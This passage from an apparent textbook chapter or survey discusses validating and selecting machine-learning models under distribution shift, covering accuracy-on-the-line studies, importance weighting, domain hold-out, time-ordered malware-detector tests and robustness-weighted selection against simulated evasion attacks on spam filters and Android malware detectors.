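| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
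| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with random Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The finding extends to hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line rather than off it. An analyst who cross-validated those settings on the original photographs would have chosen well for the new ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that, where the pattern holds, choosing a model for shifted data reduces to choosing the best one on ordinary data.

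Other work supports this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with methods designed for unfamiliar data sources and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of those methods across seven datasets. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026), a study of classifiers that recognise which language a speaker is using, information about the target conditions improved model selection only marginally. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) moved a test of AI agents to other scientific disciplines, and the top five agents remained statistically tied. This is weak evidence because the new test had only 19 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

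A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the line is precise enough for choosing a robustness level. The models in these plots range from poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a wide range very well even if models with similar accuracy often change order under the shift. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to its re-creations, the line predicts accuracy to within one percentage point. In the running example, "none" and "medium" differ in clean accuracy by only one point.

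### Why an attacker can break the line

A small model by Miller and colleagues helps to explain both the line and its limits. Two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, have features that follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and α, β and γ are positive constants (this γ has nothing to do with the SVM's). For a linear classifier with weights θ, working out the two accuracies gives

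$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term places all classifiers on one straight line. The second depends on the angle between the weights θ and the shift Δ. If Δ is random and there are d features, the size of θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 features that is 0.01, so every classifier stays close to the line.

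An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can point Δ directly against them, making the fraction −1, a hundred times the typical size for a random Δ. A second classifier with the same ordinary accuracy but different weights may lose far less to the same Δ. D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a theoretical model of a neural network, where a small shift aimed at one network roughly tripled its error and barely affected another with the same test error.

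Miller and colleagues state that adversarial shifts do not follow the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Models from ordinary training usually have little or no resistance to adversarial examples, while several other training methods provide some, often by giving up some clean accuracy. The trend therefore does not rebut the argument that past data alone cannot settle the choice when the robustness level concerns evasion. It is a serious objection only for shifts that nobody aims at the model.

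### Exceptions without an attacker

Even there it has exceptions. The small model can partly explain one of them, random Gaussian noise (the last row of the table), because the line depends on the shift preserving the correlations among the features. When Miller and colleagues replaced the noise with noise that had the same correlations as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

A more practical exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, used to train and test models that detect breast cancer that has spread. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals that supplied the training data were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate at a new hospital.

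Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same collection to retrain the last layer of ten pretrained networks many times, with different seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. To see a wider range of models, they also trained sets of classifiers with an added penalty that makes them rely on different features. Among these, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar hospitals and then fell, so choosing by accuracy on familiar hospitals would have missed the best models for the new one.

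They suggest that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models those studies sampled. When they kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and put all the networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets. This weakens the objection considerably, because the length of training is the sort of setting people choose by validation.

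Models with higher accuracy on past data can have lower accuracy on new data when a feature is helpful in one distribution and misleading in the other. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies another cause, which is wrong labels in the training data combined with many irrelevant features. A model that fits the wrong labels has to use the irrelevant features, which can then reduce its accuracy when their distribution changes.

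### The choice of test data

How often the line holds also depends on which shifts researchers test. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images with accuracy on several variants. The correlation was 0.99 for two variants similar to the original, including ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and a set of deliberately difficult images. For AI agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks. Testing only on the similar ImageNet variants would therefore give researchers far more confidence in rankings than testing only on sketches.

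A single shifted test set can also contain opposing patterns. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, and tested them on images from a new hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for the subset of the new images on which the correlation was lowest. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better in ordinary testing tended to do worse on those images.

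A search for subsets with negative correlations will tend to find some, so the researchers measured the correlations on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the search was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. The size of the effect varied a lot between data sets. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest clearly negative subset made up only 6% of the images. Vision-language models, tested without training on these data sets, kept positive correlations throughout, although they may have seen some of the images before.

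As in the running example, overall accuracy is a weighted average, so changing the proportions can change how the models rank. A clinic whose patients resemble the 55,000 would need a different model from the one that is most accurate on the full set.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question what the line is evidence of. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a useful example. If the cows in a photo collection mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass. A new collection that also shows cows on grass will not expose the mistake, and the models that exploit grass best may score highest on both. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such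 reliance, and show that the strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data then disappears. Because most leading benchmarks still have this correlation, the researchers conclude that these benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether models depend on misleading features.

Another possible explanation is that benchmarks show the line because most real shifts are mild, in which case the line is good news for anyone who relies on validation. Which explanation is right depends on how well the benchmarks represent the changes that models meet in use, and more correlations from the same benchmarks can't settle that. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and they advise practitioners to use the benchmark most similar to their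 own problem. This advice is sensible, but judging similarity requires some idea of what the future data will look like.

### A weaker assumption than stationarity

Under accuracy on the line, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall near a rising line. If the candidate models follow that line closely enough across a group of shifts, the best robustness level doesn't depend on which of those distributions the model operates in, and ordinary validation picks the right model. The distribution can change, as long as the candidates keep the same ranking by accuracy.

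It is still an assumption about P_use, and the collected data alone cannot confirm it. Researchers found every correlation in this literature using labelled data from both sides of a shift. Miller and colleagues suggest that a practitioner who has seen a linear trend under one shift can reasonably expect it under similar ones. An analyst with some data from a later date or another site can look for the trend, but a single archive from a single period contains no shifted data to compare.

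## Validation adapted to a change that is partly known

Analysts often know something about a coming change. A firm knows it is about to open an office in Madrid, and a maker of malware detectors knows how much malware changed last year. Several methods build such knowledge into validation. They all still use data that has already been collected, so each needs an assumption to replace stationarity. That assumption determines which robustness parameters the method can set.

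### Reweighting the validation cases

Suppose that the coming change is a covariate shift, so that P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct the cross-validation score by multiplying the loss on each left-out case by a weight, its "importance":

$$\mathrm{IWCV}_k(h)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|F_j|}\sum_{i\in F_j}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(\hat f_h^{(-j)}(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\mathrm{use}}(x)}{P_D(x)}$$

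An email of a kind that will be five times as common in use as in the archive counts five times. To see why this works, take a fixed model f and average its weighted loss over the distribution of the collected data:

$$\sum_{x,y}\frac{P_{\mathrm{use}}(x)}{P_D(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,P_D(x)=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,P_{\mathrm{use}}(x)=R_{\mathrm{use}}(f)$$

P_D(x) cancels, leaving the average loss in use. This step requires P(y | x) to be the same in the archive and in use, and the archive's distribution to include every kind of input that will occur in use. Under these conditions, the result holds for any loss, model and training method.

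For the firm with the Madrid office, suppose that two settings of the filter, A and B, have these error rates:

| | English mail | Spanish mail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the archive | 90% | 10% |
| Share of next year's mail | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Error rate with setting A | 2% | 20% |
| Error rate with setting B | 4% | 8% |

Ordinary cross-validation gives A an error of 3.8% and B an error of 4.4%, so it selects A. The weighted scores are 11% for A and 6% for B, so B is the better choice for next year.

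The correction makes the score noisier. If the archive holds 1,000 emails, half of the total weight falls on the 100 Spanish ones. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 360. With only 10 Spanish emails in the archive, each would have a weight of 50, the effective sample size would drop to about 40, and a single mistake on a Spanish email would add 5 percentage points to the score. With no Spanish emails, reweighting would be impossible.

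Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score can still lead to a bad choice if its variance is high. In their experiments, they use the score to choose how strongly the weights should count in training, on a scale from 0 (ignore them) to 1. In one simulation, they used a straight line to predict a curve in a region with few training points. Weighted cross-validation led to an average test error of 0.077, against 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best choice in hindsight.

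The gains were much smaller on real data. The team used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, whose signals had changed between sessions. A classifier had to tell two intended commands apart. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and tied on the other eleven. The team estimated the weights from unlabelled recordings from the first half of each new session.

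*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* argues that weighting is still needed even though a flexible enough model can fit the right answer everywhere. Too flexible a model has a large variance, so the analyst has to choose how flexible to make it, and ordinary cross-validation is biased for that choice too. The weights remain a weak point because estimating them usually involves settings that the weighted score cannot be used to choose, since computing it requires the weights.

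Reweighting can also do harm if the label rule changes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a pair of cases that show how much. In a numerical version, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The analyst must choose a threshold below which the classifier predicts 1 and above which it predicts 0. The best threshold for the collected data is 0.7, with an error of 10%. All new inputs will lie between 0.9 and 1, so reweighting counts only that range and moves the threshold to 1. This cuts the error on new inputs from 100% to 0 if the labels there are still 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they have changed to 0. The analyst cannot determine whether to reweight from the labelled archive and the unlabelled new inputs, because they are identical in both cases.

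Weighting could help set a robustness parameter against an attack that the archive already contains. If 1% of archived emails arrived under attack and the analyst expects 10% next year, weighting those emails by 10 and the rest by 0.91 turns the score into an estimate for p = 0.10. The analyst still has to supply the 10% and assume that the attackers will keep their methods. Weighting fails against an attacker who has not yet acted, because the archive contains no attacked emails to weight. A spammer can also break the condition on labels by copying wording that until now occurred only in legitimate mail.

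### Holding out whole domains

Analysts with data from several domains (separate sources such as hospitals, cameras or offices) can leave out one domain at a time and measure how well a model performs on a source it wasn't trained on. The study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which the previous section cited for its finding about ordinary training, also tested three rules for choosing hyperparameters. Its software, DomainBed, hides one domain, trains on the others, and tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for each training method. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, in percent, on the hidden domains. The last column excludes one of the seven data sets, Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains.

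| Selection rule | What it assumes | All seven data sets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate on held-out parts of the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave out each training domain in turn | Old and new domains come from one population of domains | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Validate on labelled data from the hidden domain | Such data exist | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

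Leaving out whole domains for validation imitates the real task most closely, but it did worst. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, the method was less than a point behind the simplest rule. The gap on Colored MNIST is likely due to its having only three domains. With one hidden for the test and another left out for validation, each candidate trains on a single domain, where nothing indicates that colour is unreliable.

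On the same data set, Colored MNIST, accuracy could depend heavily on how the researchers chose hyperparameters. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, reached 70.2% when they chose its hyperparameters on the hidden domain, but only 51.8% with validation on the training domains and 36.3% with whole domains left out. Good settings were among the candidates, but validation without data from the hidden domain did not select them. Still, no method clearly beat ordinary training on average under any of the three selection rules.

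Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it unfair to compare methods by choosing their hyperparameters on the hidden domain, because that domain is supposed to be unseen. They argue that a training method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters, and that any rule for choosing them assumes something about the new domain that the available data cannot test.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that versions of a model with high validation accuracy on the training domains often did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading correlations shared by the training and validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps validation on the training domains because it leaks no information about the test data, but still lists model selection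 as a fundamental open problem. It also cites evidence that choosing a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst works better than choosing by average accuracy, although this requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

The 2025 and 2026 studies in the previous section don't settle whether simple validation is reliable when data shifts. It often selects good models on current benchmarks, but those benchmarks may contain too few of the shifts that change how models rank.

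An analyst could reasonably choose a robustness level by leaving out domains if the new hospital or office will resemble the known ones. The estimate's precision depends on the number of domains, so it is rough when there are few. If a model's accuracy on three left-out hospitals is 90%, 80% and 60%, the average is 77% with a standard error of about 9 points, and more images from the same three hospitals would hardly reduce that error. An analyst could also treat each past spam campaign as a domain. That would estimate performance against another campaign of the same general kind, but a spammer who has studied the filter will pick a campaign that it handles badly. This method also can't be used before the first attack, because there are no past campaigns to leave out.

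### Testing in time order

When the data have dates, analysts can train on older cases and test on later ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, did this for detectors of Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained the detectors on 2014 and tested them on each month of the next two years. Their software enforces three constraints:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
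2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period have the same range of dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to recognise an app's age, for instance from the Android functions it uses.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use, which the team put at about 10%.

The last constraint matters because the team measures performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Precision rises when there are fewer harmless apps to cause false alarms. A linear SVM trained on data that was 90% malware had an F1 of 0.45 when 10% of the later apps were malicious, and 0.94 when 90% were.

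To compare detectors over a whole test period, the team computes the area under time (AUT). If F_k is the F1 in month k of N, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_k+F_{k+1}}{2}$$

A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 every month, so AUT doesn't show how fast performance falls.

The SVM's F1 fell from 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation to 0.58 when the data were split in time order, and a random forest's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Random folds had put members of nearly every malware family in the training data, but new families keep appearing once a detector is in use. A neural network did about as well as the SVM in cross-validation but better over the two later years, with an AUT of 0.64 against the SVM's 0.58.

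Pendlebury and colleagues also use time order to choose a setting, the share of malware in the training data. A higher share makes the detector catch more malware and raise more false alarms. The procedure is:

1. Split the training year into its first eight months and its last four.
2. Train on the eight months with 10% malware and compute the AUT on the four.
3. Raise the share in small steps by removing harmless apps, keeping those about which the detector is least certain. Retrain and recompute the AUT each time.
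4. Keep the share with the highest AUT among those with an overall error rate of at most 10%.
5. Train the final detector on the full year with that share.

This procedure assumes that the change from the first eight months to the last four resembles the change still to come, rather than assuming stationarity. It chose 25% malware in the training data for the SVM and the neural network, and 50% for the random forest. These choices raised the AUT over the next two years from 0.58 to 0.62 for the SVM, from 0.32 to 0.53 for the random forest, and from 0.64 to 0.65 for the network. The number of malicious apps the SVM missed fell from 3,851 to 2,815, but its false alarms rose from 965 to 2,156.

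*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. All five original researchers took part, so it is not an independent replication. The main finding held. An SVM and a neural network scored 0.85 and 0.84 in ten-fold cross-validation, but their AUT over four later years was 0.50 and 0.49. The network's advantage in the second year did not last, and the team withdrew its earlier suggestion that deep learning resists change better. Malware in Windows programs and PDF files changed less during the periods studied, and tuning raised the AUT from 0.80 to 0.83 for Windows programs and from 0.97 to 0.98 for PDF files.

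The longer test period shows that past change was a useful guide to tuning for a while, after which the setting needed revision. Tuning the SVM for precision raised its AUT for precision from 0.85 to 0.87 over the first two years, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.72 over all four. The best share of malware in the training data also varied with the training year. For F1, it was 55% for the SVM and 20% for the network when they trained on 2014, and 35% for both when they trained on 2015 or 2016.

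Security studies often ignore such precautions. Of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, 73% had at least some data snooping, meaning that training used information that would be unavailable in practice. Examples are training on apps from after the test period, using the test set to help choose features, and removing outliers using statistics of the whole collection. Sampling bias, a mismatch between the collected data and the real problem, affected 90%. At least five of the 30 papers tuned to some degree on their test data, which Arp and colleagues count separately. Others may have done so too, because some papers did not describe their tuning. This mistake is especially misleading for a robustness parameter, because the chosen level then reflects the attack or shift it was supposed to anticipate.

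Testing in time order is suitable for choosing the memory window W from the section on robustness parameters, provided that next year's drift is about as fast as last year's. It can also inform the choice of defence against attackers who are already active. Malware authors react to detectors, so later apps contain some of their past reactions. No such record exists for an attacker who has not yet acted. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks as an artificially induced worst case of drift and leave that problem open.

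### A small labelled sample from the new setting

A few labels from after the change can improve a detector substantially. Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month after labelling the 1% of new apps that each detector classified with the least certainty. This took 1,993 labels over four years, about 42 a month. It raised the AUT from 0.50 to 0.63 for the SVM and from 0.49 to 0.65 for the neural network. Labelling all 201,490 apps raised it to 0.79 and 0.82, so 1% of the labels gave nearly half the improvement of labelling every app. Tuning the share of malware without new labels had raised the AUT by only 0.01 and 0.04.

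The analyst can also use new labels for validation, but should then pick the cases at random, because the least certain ones would make every model look worse than it is. In the running example with p = 0.10, "medium" is right on 93.4% of emails and "none" on 90.3%. With a sample of 200 emails, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this difference is hard to detect. With 2,000 emails, the standard error is about 0.6 points.

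An analyst with few new labels and a large archive of old ones may want to use both. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) study training that minimises a weighted average of the error on old and new data. They derive the best weighting from the sizes of the two samples, the distance between the distributions and the complexity of the models. Roughly, the new sample should get more weight as it grows and as the two distributions move apart.

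This approach assumes that the data are stationary after the change, so that future cases resemble the new sample. That is often reasonable for a new hospital, but a sample of an attack exists only once the attack has begun. A firm could keep the "none", "medium" and "strong" filters ready and switch between them as labels come in, accepting the losses until then. This works less well against an attacker who changes methods after each switch, and Arp and colleagues advise designers to assume in most cases that attackers will adapt to the system.

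### Unlabelled data and the impossibility results

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting are usually much cheaper than labels, since the new office's mail arrives whether or not anyone sorts it. Several methods try to select or train models with such inputs alone. Their justification is a bound of the kind described in the first section, which Ben-David, Luu and colleagues take from earlier work. For any classifier f in the class under consideration,

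$$R_{\mathrm{use}}(f)\;\le\;R_D(f)+d+e^{*}$$

The distance d measures how much the two input distributions differ, as far as classifiers in this class can detect. The quantity e* is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, but estimating e* requires labels from the new setting, so a validator without them has to assume that e* is small.

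Some training methods transform the inputs so that old and new data look alike, which makes d small. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the objective of many such methods is minimized but the error on the new data is arbitrarily bad. This can happen if half of the mail is spam in both the old and the new office, and the transformation makes the new office's legitimate mail look like the old office's spam and its spam look like the old office's legitimate mail. The two distributions then match perfectly, but a filter that makes no mistakes on the old mail gets every new email wrong.

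Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem in general using only labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. They consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small d and a small e*. A small d and a small e* together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. Under either of those pairs of assumptions, for any algorithm and any sample size, there is a task on which the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

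The proof for a small d without a small e* goes like this:

1. Place many points close together on a line. The old data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with label 0. The new inputs occupy the even-numbered ones.
2. Old and new points alternate, so the simple classifiers in the class can hardly tell the two distributions apart, and d is tiny.
3. No point occurs in both data sets. Covariate shift, which only says that the same input keeps the same label rule, therefore holds whatever the labels of the even points are.
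4. Consider one future in which all the even points have label 0 and another in which they all have label 1. The algorithm receives the same data in both.
5. Each answer it gives is right in one future and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

This argument has the same structure as the general one in the previous section, but it is stronger because the algorithm now also receives the new inputs.

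Labels that flip between neighbouring points may seem artificial, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues agree that adaptation often works in practice. Their theorems concern guarantees rather than how often adaptation fails, but they reveal a weakness in the usual appeal to covariate shift. The same email rarely appears in both the archive and the new mail, so an assumption about identical emails is of little use unless one also assumes that similar emails have similar labels.

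Under stronger assumptions, unlabelled data provably help. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, describe settings in which a learner with a large unlabelled sample from the new distribution needs only roughly as many labelled examples from the old distribution as ordinary learning requires. They also show that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

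Validation with unlabelled data cannot set a robustness parameter before an attack, because there are no attacked inputs to collect yet. Once an attack begins, a jump in d may reveal it, but the attacker decides what the new inputs look like. A spammer who imitates ordinary office mail can keep d small while making e* large, and the defender cannot measure e* without labels.

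## Scoring a model by accuracy plus weighted robustness

A designer who has no attacked inputs to validate on can make some. The designer of a spam filter can take the spam in the archive, alter each message the way a spammer might, and count how many the filter still catches. Demontis and colleagues, whose malware detector with limited weights came up earlier, use this kind of count to choose a model's settings. They pick the settings h that maximise

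$$A(f_h)+\lambda\,S(f_h)$$

where f_h is the model trained with settings h. A is its clean accuracy. S, the robustness term, estimates how well the model does under attack, or how much effort an attacker needs to fool it. The weight λ says how much S counts against A. At λ = 0 the rule is ordinary model selection.

### Cross-validation with simulated attacks

The designer first has to describe the attacker. Biggio and colleagues ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge of the classifier and ability to change the data. One such description is a spammer who wants as much spam as possible to get through, knows every weight in the filter, and can change up to five words per email. With five folds, the procedure then runs as follows:

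1. Divide the emails into five folds, as in ordinary cross-validation.
2. Pick a candidate setting and train a filter with it on four of the folds.
3. Score the filter on the fifth fold as it stands. This gives A for that fold.
4. Copy the fifth fold. In each spam email in the copy, make the most harmful change that the description of the attacker allows. Leave the legitimate mail alone.
5. Score the same filter on the altered copy. This gives S for that fold.
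6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other folds left out, average the five values of A and of S, and compute A + λS.

As usual, the designer keeps the candidate with the best total and retrains it on all the emails. The designer must simulate the spammer's attack separately for each filter, because the best words to change depend on the filter's weights.

In the running example, suppose S is accuracy under attack and λ is 0.1. In percentage points, "none" scores 97 + 3 = 100, "medium" scores 96 + 7 = 103 and "strong" scores 92 + 8.5 = 100.5, so the designer picks "medium". The designer would pick "none" with λ = 0.01 and "strong" with λ = 0.5.

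Most of ordinary cross-validation survives in this procedure. The folds are the same, every filter still faces emails that it did not train on, and the designer still averages over folds. Only the stationarity assumption changes, and only for the cases that the attacker touches. Biggio and colleagues write the distribution of inputs within each class y as a mixture:

$$P_{\mathrm{use}}(x\mid y)=(1-q_y)\,P_D(x\mid y)+q_y\,P_{\mathrm{att}}(x\mid y)$$

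Here q_y is the share of class y that the attacker manipulates, and P_att is the distribution of the manipulated cases. The untouched cases still follow P_D. Scoring the unaltered fold sets q_y to 0 for both classes, and scoring the altered copy sets it to 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. P_att rarely has a formula, so the altered emails serve as a sample from it.

Biggio and colleagues expect the bias and variance of these estimates to be similar to those of ordinary cross-validation, since the resampling is the same. This is reasonable, but it concerns only sampling error. The designer cannot learn from more emails whether spammers will change five words or fifty, and has to predict this when describing the attacker.

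The framework also covers poisoning, where the designer alters the training folds but not the test folds. Some poisoning attacks build their bad examples one at a time, because the best next example depends on those already in the training set. The unaltered examples may also drift, so Biggio and colleagues suggest giving them a distribution that changes over time.

### A malware detector with capped weights

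Demontis and colleagues tried the rule on Drebin, an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin inspects an app's files without running the app and records which of a long list of features are present, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a particular system function, or a network address. A linear SVM then flags the app if its score f(x) is zero or more.

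As in the earlier example of the spam email with four telltale words, the aim is to even out the weights. If |w_(1)| is the largest weight in absolute value, |w_(2)| the next largest and so on, the drop in score after K changes has two limits:

$$f(x)-f(x')\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;K\,\max_j|w_j|$$

A malicious app with a score of 4 can evade detection after two changes if the two largest weights are 2.5 each. If no weight exceeds 0.5, the attacker needs at least nine changes. The secure SVM therefore trains like an ordinary one, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper bound. When the bounds are tight, most weights end up at one of them. The drawback is that the detector has to store and check nearly all of its features.

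The two bounds are the robustness parameters here. Demontis and colleagues tried upper bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower bounds of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, which makes nine combinations, and compared them by five-fold cross-validation. They left the SVM's own parameter C at 1 because changing it had made little difference in preliminary tests. For A they took the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. For S they averaged the same measure over attacks of growing size:

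$$S=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}A_m$$

where A_m is the detection rate when the attacker may change up to m features in each malicious app. The average spares the designer from betting on a single attack budget, although someone still has to choose the largest one, M, and every budget up to M counts equally. The simulated attacker knows all the weights and can add any feature. It can delete features from the program code, but not from the manifest, the file in which an app lists its permissions and components, because the app would stop working. They set λ to 0.01 to avoid giving up more detection of ordinary malware than necessary.

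The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners had flagged it. In each of ten runs, the team trained the detectors on 30,000 randomly chosen apps and tested them on about 67,000 others. The team set aside the remaining 30,000 for attackers who have to build their own imitation of the detector. Of more than a million features, the team kept the 10,000 that best separated the two classes.

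Without an attack, the secure SVM detected only slightly less malware than the alternatives. The best of these, an average of 50 SVMs trained on different parts of the data, detected more than 96%. An attacker with full knowledge had to change two features to reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to reduce the secure SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the secure one.

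Cross-validation with simulated attacks also selected a looser limit for positive weights than for negative ones. As a result, the best attack on the secure SVM mostly deletes suspicious features, while the best attack on the ordinary SVM mostly adds innocent-looking ones. Deleting is harder in practice because an attacker who hides a suspicious system call has to encrypt it and then decrypt it while the app runs, and one mistake can crash the app. S counts each addition or deletion as one change, so it may understate the gain in security.

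The experiment is better evidence for capping weights than for the A + λS rule. All nine candidates kept every weight between −1 and 1, far below the ordinary SVM's 2.5, so even the least suitable would probably have resisted the attack better than the ordinary SVM. To isolate the effect of λS, one would have to compare the chosen bounds with those selected using clean accuracy alone. The splits were also random, and time-ordered tests of Android malware detectors have shown how much random splits can inflate A.

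Two further tests show how much the result depends on the attacker. In the first, the team used a commercial tool to obfuscate about 1,500 malicious apps in seven ways, without targeting a particular detector. Detection rates never fell below 90%, even for the ordinary SVM. In the second, an attacker who imitates harmless apps and may change a very large number of features can make malicious and harmless apps look almost identical to the detector. No choice of weights helps in that case, and the designer would need features that are harder to fake.

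### Choosing features that are hard to exploit

The same sum can decide which features a classifier uses at all. A filter with a vocabulary of 100 words is faster than one with 500 and may be just as accurate, but a spammer may need to change fewer words to get past it. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, therefore select the set of features that maximises A + λS, where A is clean accuracy and S measures the attacker's effort. For each malicious case x, they look for the nearest altered version x′ that the classifier accepts as legitimate, and average the distances:

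$$S=\operatorname*{average}_{x\ \text{malicious}}\;\min_{x'}\big\{c(x',x):\ g(x')<0\big\}$$

The function g is the classifier's score, which is negative for cases it labels legitimate, and c counts the changes. For a spam filter, S is the average number of words that a spammer has to change. With a linear filter, the attack changes the most influential words first and stops when the score drops below zero. With a curved decision boundary, it moves the malicious case step by step in the direction that lowers the score, then back towards the original while the classifier still labels it legitimate. This search can get stuck, so the team runs it from both the malicious case and the nearest legitimate one, and keeps the result closer to the original.

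Trying every possible set of features is out of the question, so the method builds one up. Forward selection works like this:

1. Start with no features.
2. For each feature not yet in the set, add it provisionally, train the classifier and estimate A and S by cross-validation.
3. Divide λ by the largest S among these candidates.
4. Permanently add the feature with the highest A + λS, using the rescaled λ.
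5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set has the required size.

Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at a time by the same rule.

Step 3 has to rescale S because A is a fraction while S is a number of words, which tends to grow with the number of features. After rescaling, the candidate that is hardest to evade always gets exactly λ from the robustness term. If λ is 0.5 and evading the hardest candidate takes 10 changed words on average, a candidate that takes 9.8 scores 0.01 lower on this term, which is equivalent to one percentage point of accuracy. If the hardest candidate took only 5 words, the same difference of 0.2 words would be equivalent to two points. As a side effect, rescaling therefore makes an extra word count for less once the filter is already hard to evade, which may be sensible.

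The method needs a lot of computing. Selecting 100 words out of 500 means evaluating 500 + 499 + … + 401 = 45,050 candidate sets, and each set requires five rounds of training and a simulated attack on every spam email in the left-out folds. Zhang and colleagues reply that designers often select features offline, when the extra time may not matter.

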